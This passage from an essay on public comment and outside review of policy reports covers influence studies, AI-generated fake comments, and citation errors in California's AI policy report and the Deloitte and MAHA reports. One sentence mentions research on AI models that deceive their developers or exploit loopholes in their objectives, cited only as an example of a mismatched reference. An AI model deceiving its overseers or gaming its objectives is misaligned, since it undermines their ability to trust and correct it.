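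Newer studies replace some of this judgment with software. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) use a plagiarism-detection program to find wording that a comment and the final rule share. Such a program can process far more comments than students can, and it produces the same result each time. But it misses requests that the agency granted in its own words, and it may credit a commenter who merely quoted the same statute as the agency.

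Neither method shows whether a comment corrected a mistake. Wagner's students sorted comments into types such as substantive points, paperwork and compliance deadlines. If EPA dropped a requirement because a company proved that the necessary equipment didn't exist, the change was counted the same way as one EPA made to avoid a lawsuit. The 83 percent therefore measures the direction of the changes, and an unknown share of those changes were corrections.

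### Why a match doesn't prove cause

Among the EPA rules, those that drew more industry comments also tended to have more changes that weakened them, with a correlation of 0.56. The number of industry comments statistically accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in such changes (0.56 squared).

But the number of comments from public interest groups also rose with the number of changes in industry's favour. This is not evidence that environmental groups persuaded EPA to go easier on polluters. Wagner and colleagues explain that comments from both sides increase together. A contested rule with many provisions attracts more comments from everybody and has more provisions that can be changed. This may also explain some of the correlation between industry comments and changes in industry's favour.

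An agency that expects objections can also propose a stricter rule than it wants. Suppose officials want to let a factory emit 50 kilograms of a chemical a day. They propose a limit of 40, industry complains, and they raise it to 50. The students would record a success for industry, although the officials got the limit they wanted. Wagner and colleagues consider this possibility for the EPA rules.

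The students could just as easily miss real influence. If officials had planned a limit of 40 and a company persuaded them to change it to 50 before they published the proposal, the proposed and final rules would both set 50, and the students would record no influence. This is a serious gap, because EPA logged an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before it published a proposal, and more than half were informal. Industry accounted for an average of 84 informal contacts per rule, and public interest groups for 0.7.

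Wagner and colleagues write that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts at this stage as public interest groups, but their own averages give a ratio of 120. Industry's 84 informal contacts and its 86 written exchanges over formal information requests add up to 170, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the ratio. The imbalance is enormous either way, but a reader who checked the arithmetic could have caught the error before it was published.

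Even an accurate ratio wouldn't prove that industry controlled the result. In Remapping Debate's *Regulators don't listen to us*, Wagner and others warned against concluding from lopsided contacts that businesses make all the decisions. Public interest groups may not be trying as hard, or the agency may be consulting industry closely to protect itself from lawsuits.

The published comments on California's draft and NIST's guidance are far too few for statistics like these.

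### Mass campaigns and machine-written comments

Hundreds of thousands of people sometimes comment on a single rule, usually because a campaign group has given them a letter to sign. In *Public Pressure*, Devin Judge-Lord used text matching to link millions of comments to the campaigns behind them. Public interest organisations had mobilised most of these comments, and a few large groups dominated. Companies posing as ordinary citizens accounted for far fewer.

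Mass comment campaigns seem to have little effect on the details of a rule. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 campaigns at EPA between 2012 and 2016 and found the agency less responsive to them than to other comments. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that helps explain why. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information.

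Cuéllar (2004), an earlier draft of his article, examined the Treasury rules that carried out section 314 of the USA Patriot Act, which gave law enforcement more access to private financial information. More than 70 percent of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy. Treasury didn't mention privacy in its discussion of the final rule, but it made several administrative changes that banks and other businesses had requested.

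Moving comments online didn't produce many more detailed letters from the public. Coglianese (2006) found that individual input usually stayed sparse because the main obstacles were motivation and the technical knowledge needed to understand a proposal. Language models may lower the second obstacle. Someone who understands a problem but can't write like a lawyer can now use one to produce a letter that looks professional.

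The same tools make it easy to invent commenters. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model that was primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell them from human comments did about as well as guessing. Weiss later told the agency what he had done.

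Fake comments distort a count of opinions more than they distort a search for errors, because authors can check a correction against its source whether a person or a machine wrote it. But checking invented references and plausible false corrections would take up the authors' time.

Officials also use language models to sort comments. In 2025 the UK government reported that its tool Consult had grouped more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results very close to those of human analysts. Sorting by theme helps officials learn what most people want, but it is poorly suited to finding corrections, because a correction may appear in only one letter, which is too few to form a theme. A tool for a commissioned report would need a separate instruction to list every sentence in the draft that commenters say is false, along with the evidence they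 offer.

### The AI Action Plan: a call for ideas

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into a national plan for AI. It received more than 10,000 comments, from private individuals as well as the largest AI developers. The government published the plan that July.

Commenters had no draft of the plan to correct. A call for ideas can still prevent errors, because it may alert the authors to a study they didn't know before they start writing. But commenters responding to such a call can't check whether the authors then describe the study correctly.

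Volume is also a practical problem. Reading 10,000 comments at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. If staff read a random sample of 500 instead, they would learn the main opinions fairly accurately but have only a 5 percent chance of seeing any particular comment, such as the only one that mentioned an important study.

Influence is harder to measure here than in rulemaking because there is no earlier version to compare with the plan. The executive order that called for the plan had already made American dominance in AI its aim, so a company that asked for lighter regulation may have been requesting what officials intended anyway. Counting how many of a company's requests appear in the plan therefore measures agreement rather than influence. Sorting the comments by sender and theme would likewise describe what people asked for without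 showing what their comments changed.

### Does comment mainly collect positions?

The rulemaking research is the best available support for a sceptical view of public comment, which runs as follows:

1. Those with the most at stake write the most.
2. They write what serves their interests.
3. Authors respond to the volume of comments or to the skill with which people write them.
4. So the changes that follow mostly reflect the positions of well-organised groups, and correct few errors.

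The claim that comments come from those with the most at stake is true of detailed comments from organisations. Industry took part in all 90 of the EPA rules, and public interest groups in 48 percent of them. The claim is false for the raw number of comments on some rules, as the Treasury case shows. People who breathe polluted air also have a great deal at stake, but each of them has less money at stake in a particular paragraph than the factory owner does, and usually has no lawyer to read it.

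Commenters probably write what serves them, but this supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The research that Holm and Goodwin describe found that organised interests sent massive comments, apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A company preparing for court has a strong motive to find real mistakes in the agency's analysis because they can help it win.

Selective reporting of errors can nevertheless bias a text. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors about a technology, of which ten make it look too dangerous and ten make it look too safe. The developer reports eight of the errors that exaggerate the danger and one of those that understate it, and the authors correct all nine. The draft is now more accurate, with 11 errors, but it is also more biased, because nine of the 11 make the technology look too safe.

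Suppose a campaign group with the opposite motives also reads the draft and has the same chances in reverse, independently of the developer. On average, fewer than four errors would remain, split evenly between the two kinds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that public interest groups took no part in more than half of the EPA rules.

The evidence on what authors respond to is mixed. Studies of mass campaigns suggest that volume alone achieves little. Skill seems to matter more, since Cuéllar found that an agency was more likely to accept sophisticated comments even after he controlled for who had sent them. Sceptics take this as proof that good lawyers win, but sophisticated comments are also more likely to identify the passage at issue, explain the objection and supply evidence. Authors who care about accuracy ought to prefer such comments. None of these studies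 compared equally polished comments that were right with ones that were wrong, which a researcher would need to do to separate the two explanations.

The evidence therefore supports only part of the sceptical conclusion. Organised interests write most of the detailed comments, and many of the changes favour them, but no one has measured how many of those changes correct errors.

### What interested parties can add

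The best reply to the sceptics is that interested parties often hold facts the authors lack. An EPA official told Coglianese, in an interview quoted by Wagner and colleagues, that the agency brought companies in early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". An industry official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document for EPA, which included technical data and a draft regulation based on the company's own operating practices. EPA could hardly have obtained all that information elsewhere, although the company chose what to include.

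AI developers have similar inside knowledge of their models, but outsiders often can't verify developers' claims. A developer's correction is most useful when it comes with a document the authors can cite. If the authors accept a correction without a document, they should attribute it to the company in the text.

In a Niskanen Center interview, Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of diverse organisations. A complaint shared by a bank and a consumer group is harder to dismiss as self-interest, which gives authors a good reason to check that passage early. It doesn't prove the complaint is accurate, since both groups may want the same favour or believe the same false statistic.

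Opponents have to take part, however. In the Treasury case, the public interest organisations that normally defend privacy apparently didn't comment, perhaps because they were busy with the many other legal changes after the attacks of September 2001. Small groups that follow AI have the same difficulty when several governments publish drafts in the same month. Authors could invite a group that is likely to disagree with the developers, and pay for its time.

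Collecting positions is also useful in itself. Cuéllar found that members of the public nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal mandate, and that interest groups didn't always raise the same ones. Such comments could show that a commissioned report has left out a subject readers care about. Mendelson (2011) argues in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* that when a rule depends on value judgments, agencies should give weight to the values people express in mass comments. Other legal scholars reply that some opinions are better informed and more carefully considered than others, so an agency shouldn't treat the comments as votes.

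People who submit comments are also a poor sample of the public. Cuéllar proposed that agencies consult a small group chosen by lot, or one that represents affected people who otherwise have no representative. Either would give report writers a better idea of what informed citizens think than campaign letters do. The California group he later co-led described only an open form for public input.

### No duty to answer

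A US agency that ignores a well-supported objection risks losing in court. Wagner and colleagues cite a case study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that found formal comments were the most influential source of input because they created an immediate risk of litigation. The comparison with commissioned reports fails here because nobody can sue over an unanswered comment on California's report or the International AI Safety Report.

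The lack of court review for commissioned reports probably reduces the advantage of commenters with good lawyers, but it also removes the main outside pressure to deal with inconvenient corrections. In rulemaking, a company or an environmental group that can afford to sue can force an agency to explain itself. A commenter on a commissioned report has to rely on the authors' conscience and concern for their reputation.

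Those who write a commissioned report also have more freedom to revise it than an agency has to revise a rule. They can add a chapter or abandon a conclusion without asking anyone. An agency that changes a rule too much after the comment period may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again, which gives it a reason to prefer small changes, and deletions over additions. The changes that California listed were mostly modest, although this difference would lead one to expect comments to produce bolder revisions of reports than of rules.

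Companies will pay for a detailed technical comment on a rule because the final rule binds them. A commissioned report only advises, so a company may prefer to save its best evidence for the bill that follows. If so, commissioned reports receive fewer self-serving letters than EPA rules do, but also fewer of the facts that only companies have.

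## Errors found after review was over

Once a commissioned report is public, anyone can check it against its sources. California's final report still contains at least two wrong references, although 24 experts read the draft and more than 60 people and organisations commented on it.

### Two wrong references in California's final report

One of the wrong references comes from a case study of consumer products, in which Bommasani and colleagues credit early evidence on smoking and lung cancer to "Doll and Bradford". Their reference list names Richard Doll and Donald Bradford and cites "The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Smoking", published in the British Medical Journal in 1950. That paper does not exist. The volume and page numbers are those of "Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung", which Doll wrote with Austin Bradford Hill.

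The title comes, slightly altered, from a later paper by the same two men. In *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits*, Doll and Hill (1954) listed their 1950 study among a dozen earlier ones on smoking and lung cancer. According to *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)*, research on the doctors began only in 1951, so nobody could have reported their mortality in 1950. The wrong surname is easier to understand, because Kinlen's (2005) memoir, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, calls Hill "Tony Bradford Hill", and someone who knew him by that name could easily take Bradford for his surname.

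The mistake in the reference doesn't undermine the sentence it is cited for, since both papers linked smoking to lung cancer, but the two used different methods. For the 1950 paper, Doll and Hill compared the smoking histories of 709 lung cancer patients with those of other patients. For the later study, researchers recorded the smoking habits of more than 34,000 male doctors and then tracked who fell ill, which avoids the risk that illness affects what people remember. The case study is about how early policymakers had enough evidence to act, and a reader who trusts the reference would date the stronger kind of evidence four years too early.

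The other wrong reference is to a court case, *United States v. Morris*. Bommasani and colleagues cite it for the conviction and sentence of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the internet. They attribute the decision to the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York and place it on page 436 of volume 928 of the Federal Supplement, a series that prints trial court decisions.

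*United States v. Morris* was tried in the Northern District, but the 1991 decision came from the Second Circuit, an appeals court whose opinions appear in the Federal Reporter, not the Federal Supplement. The decision begins on page 504 of volume 928 of the Reporter's second series. Volume 928 of the Federal Supplement contains cases from several years later, and OpenJurist's index of it, *928 F. Supp*, opens with decisions from 1995 and 1996. The report is still correct about the sentence the trial court gave Morris, which was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

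Both references were probably in the March draft. Respondents objected to the draft's comparison with tobacco companies, so it included the smoking case, and the authors' list of changes doesn't mention adding the internet case. If both references were there, any reader of the draft could have found the mistakes with a short search. If the authors added them during revision, no outside reader had a chance to catch the mistakes.

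### A wider check

The case studies on consumer products and the early internet together cite 17 sources. A reader can find a third error without opening any of them, by comparing each entry in the reference list with the sentence that cites it. Unlike the other two errors, this one changes the meaning of the text.

Bommasani and colleagues write that weak internet security costs the United States "millions of dollars annually". In the next sentence, they put losses to consumers at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP. The American economy produces more than $20 trillion a year, so even the lower figure is at least $180 billion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology page they cite has "Hundreds of Billions" in its title, which refers to losses by the whole country, not just consumers.

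The stated cost was far too low, which weakens the paper's own case for building security in early, so the error was probably accidental. A reader looking for exaggerated risks would have had no reason to question it.

The same case study calls Morris's program "the world's first computer worm", but Xerox researchers had published an article in 1982 about worm programs they ran on their own network. The sentence has no reference, so a citation check would have missed it. One of the report's senior advisers, Jonathan Zittrain, wrote a book that the case study cites three times, so the team had an expert on the subject, but he may not have read this sentence.

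Judging by their titles, the other 14 references fit the sentences that cite them, though some are indirect. For example, the reference for the results of a 1954 American Cancer Society study is a 2008 book. The book may report the study correctly, but a reader has to find a second source to check.

Elsewhere in the report, Bommasani and colleagues write that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". The article they cite, by Geoffrey Supran and two co-authors in Science, found that 63 to 83 percent of the company's projections were accurate. The report's wording suggests instead that a typical forecast was wrong by about a quarter. The error is minor, since ExxonMobil's scientists come out as good forecasters either way. Because the numbers match, a checker who only looked for them in the article would probably miss it.

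Another problem is in the new paragraphs on risk, which public commenters never saw. One sentence describes models that deceive their developers or exploit loopholes in their objectives, but it cites a paper on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The citation probably belongs in the next sentence, which is about that ability and has no reference. The reference list includes papers on deception and loopholes, but the sentence about those behaviours doesn't cite them.

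The remaining slips are small:

- The section on public feedback sends readers to the acknowledgements on page "??", a placeholder that typesetting software prints when a cross-reference fails.
- The reference list reverses the authors of *Why Nations Fail*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.
- It turns the Consumer Product Safety Commission into the "Consumer Safety Product Commission".
- It calls the research group Palisade Research "Palisades Research".

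None of these slips changes a principle or recommendation in the report. They show that either nobody checked the whole final text against its sources before publication, or whoever did missed several mistakes.

These examples can't provide an error rate for the report. Three of the 17 references in the two case studies (about 18 percent) are faulty, but those case studies were checked because two of the references already looked wrong. Without those two, one of the remaining 15 is faulty. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.2 to 32 percent. The check would also miss most misreported results, because finding them requires opening the sources.

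### No corrections listed for the first international report

The UK government's page for the first full International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists one update after publication. On 18 February 2025, officials added translations of the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, so anyone correcting a mistake in the summary after that would have to change six versions.

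The government has since withdrawn the page and directs readers to the project's own website for updates. A correction may appear there, but it won't reach people who saved the report from the government page, or fix other reports that have repeated the mistake. The climate panel publishes lists of corrections, so a reader who doubts a figure knows where to look.

The Australian government also has a page for the 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues. Officials updated it on 1 June 2026 without saying what they had changed. The page misspells the first name of Australia's representative on the expert panel, Bronwyn Fox, as "Brownyn". It also gives the report the title of the interim edition, as the California report does in most of its text. A reader who searches for that title may find the wrong edition, whose evidence is eight months older.

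Critics of the international report have mostly disputed its scope and tone, not individual facts. The facts may be sound, or few people may have checked the references against the text, because that takes weeks and earns little credit.

### Invented references in two government reports

In 2025, readers found that two government reports, one Australian and one American, cited works that don't exist. Neither report was about AI policy, but the people who prepared them appear to have used language models, and any commissioned report could contain similar mistakes.

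Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises people on welfare. The department published Deloitte's report in July. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. The title was outside her field, and the book did not exist. Rudge found around 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the press.

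Deloitte and the department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that the consultants had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed. There had been no public draft, so outsiders first saw the report in its final form. The department had received the report before publication, but its staff either didn't check the references or missed the problem.

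Rudge also noticed that the revised version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. A new reference may well support the claim, but authors who choose it after writing the sentence are looking for agreement and can easily overlook contrary studies. The climate authors who told a reviewer "More references added" had corrected their text in much the same way.

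The American report came from the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a group of senior officials led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. President Trump had given the commission 100 days to assess the causes of childhood disease. The White House released the report on 22 May 2025, again without a public draft. The next day, the president signed the executive order on "gold standard science" that directs agencies to strengthen peer review.

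A week after the release, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the more than 500 cited sources appeared not to exist. Its reporters had searched for the papers and contacted the researchers named as authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told them she hadn't written the paper on adolescents' mental health listed under her name. Other journalists found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in text copied from it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version.

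Asking the cited researchers also uncovered errors that a title search would have missed. The commission cited a study by Mariana Figueiro on children's sleep. The study was real, so a search would have found it, but Figueiro told NOTUS that her participants had been college students. Researchers know their own results better than any reviewer does, and most would probably answer a short email asking whether a sentence describes their work correctly. The team writing a commissioned report could send such emails for its 30 most important sources in an afternoon.

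| | California report | Deloitte review | Make America Healthy Again report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review before the final text | 24 invited experts, then public comment | No public draft | No public draft |
| How the error shows | References don't match the originals | A specialist doubted a colleague's book title | Reporters searched for papers and contacted authors |
| Kind of error | Details of real works mixed up; a cost far too low | Invented works and an invented quotation | Invented works and misdescribed studies |

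The three cases in the table are too few to show that outside review prevents invented references, and they differ in other ways. California's authors were academics who published under their own names and mostly cited work they knew, so they might have avoided invented sources without any reviewers.

The smoking reference in California's report has a title that doesn't exist, but that doesn't prove a language model produced it. A person could have merged the two papers while typing, or a model could have merged them, and the reference doesn't show which happened. It differs from most invented references because its volume and page numbers lead to a real study that supports the claim.

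### Why discovered errors can't measure review

People learn about these cases because somebody found the errors. Errors that nobody has found don't appear in the record, and neither do errors that reviewers removed from a private draft. Suppose a draft contains *N* errors, review removes a share *r* of them, and readers later find a share *d* of those that remain. The number of errors that become public is then

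*D* = *N* × (1 − *r*) × *d*

Very different reports can produce the same *D*. In these invented examples, readers find four errors in each published text.

| | Errors in the draft | Removed by review | Left after publication | Found by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong review of a careless draft | 100 | 90 | 10 | 4 |
| No review of a careful draft | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Weak review, few later readers | 100 | 20 | 80 | 4 |

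Review helped greatly in the first case, and the second had no review. The third text is eight times as faulty as the others but looks just as accurate because so few people check it. Comparing the number of scandals about reviewed and unreviewed reports would therefore be a poor way to judge what review achieves.

The share of errors that readers find also depends on who is interested. Kennedy was already a controversial health secretary, so reporters had good reason to check his commission's footnotes. Deloitte's report concerned a welfare system with a troubled history, and Rudge happened to know the work of a professor the report cited. A dull technical report could cite just as many invented papers without any reader checking its references.

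False references are much more likely to come to light than omitted studies or unsupported inferences. They are easier to spot than omissions, and easier to report, because a journalist can describe an invented book in a sentence but may need a page to explain an unsupported inference. Published cases therefore make false references look like the main failure of review, even if weak inferences and omissions are more common or do more damage.

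A report published last month may have no known errors simply because people haven't had time to look for them. Reporters exposed the invented health papers within a week, but the false date for the Himalayan glaciers went uncorrected for more than two years.

There are ways to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. One is to have two people check the same published text without consulting each other. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

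total ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the first checker finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are the same. The second checker found half of the first checker's errors, which suggests a detection rate of about 50 percent, so the 10 errors are about half of a total of 20. Together the checkers found 16, so about four remain. But this estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. The experiments with planted errors suggest that checkers tend to find the same easy ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so more than four errors probably remain.

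That method measures the errors left in the final text. Measuring what review removed requires checking the draft too. California's working group published both versions, so a researcher could compare 100 randomly chosen references in the March draft with the sentences that cite them, then count how many of the faulty ones the group had corrected by June. The comparison would take about 17 hours at ten minutes per reference. The result would cover only corrections made after the draft's release, because the version the 24 experts read is still private. The International AI Safety Report's secretariat has its own early drafts, so it could run the same test on every stage of its review and publish the totals without revealing who commented.
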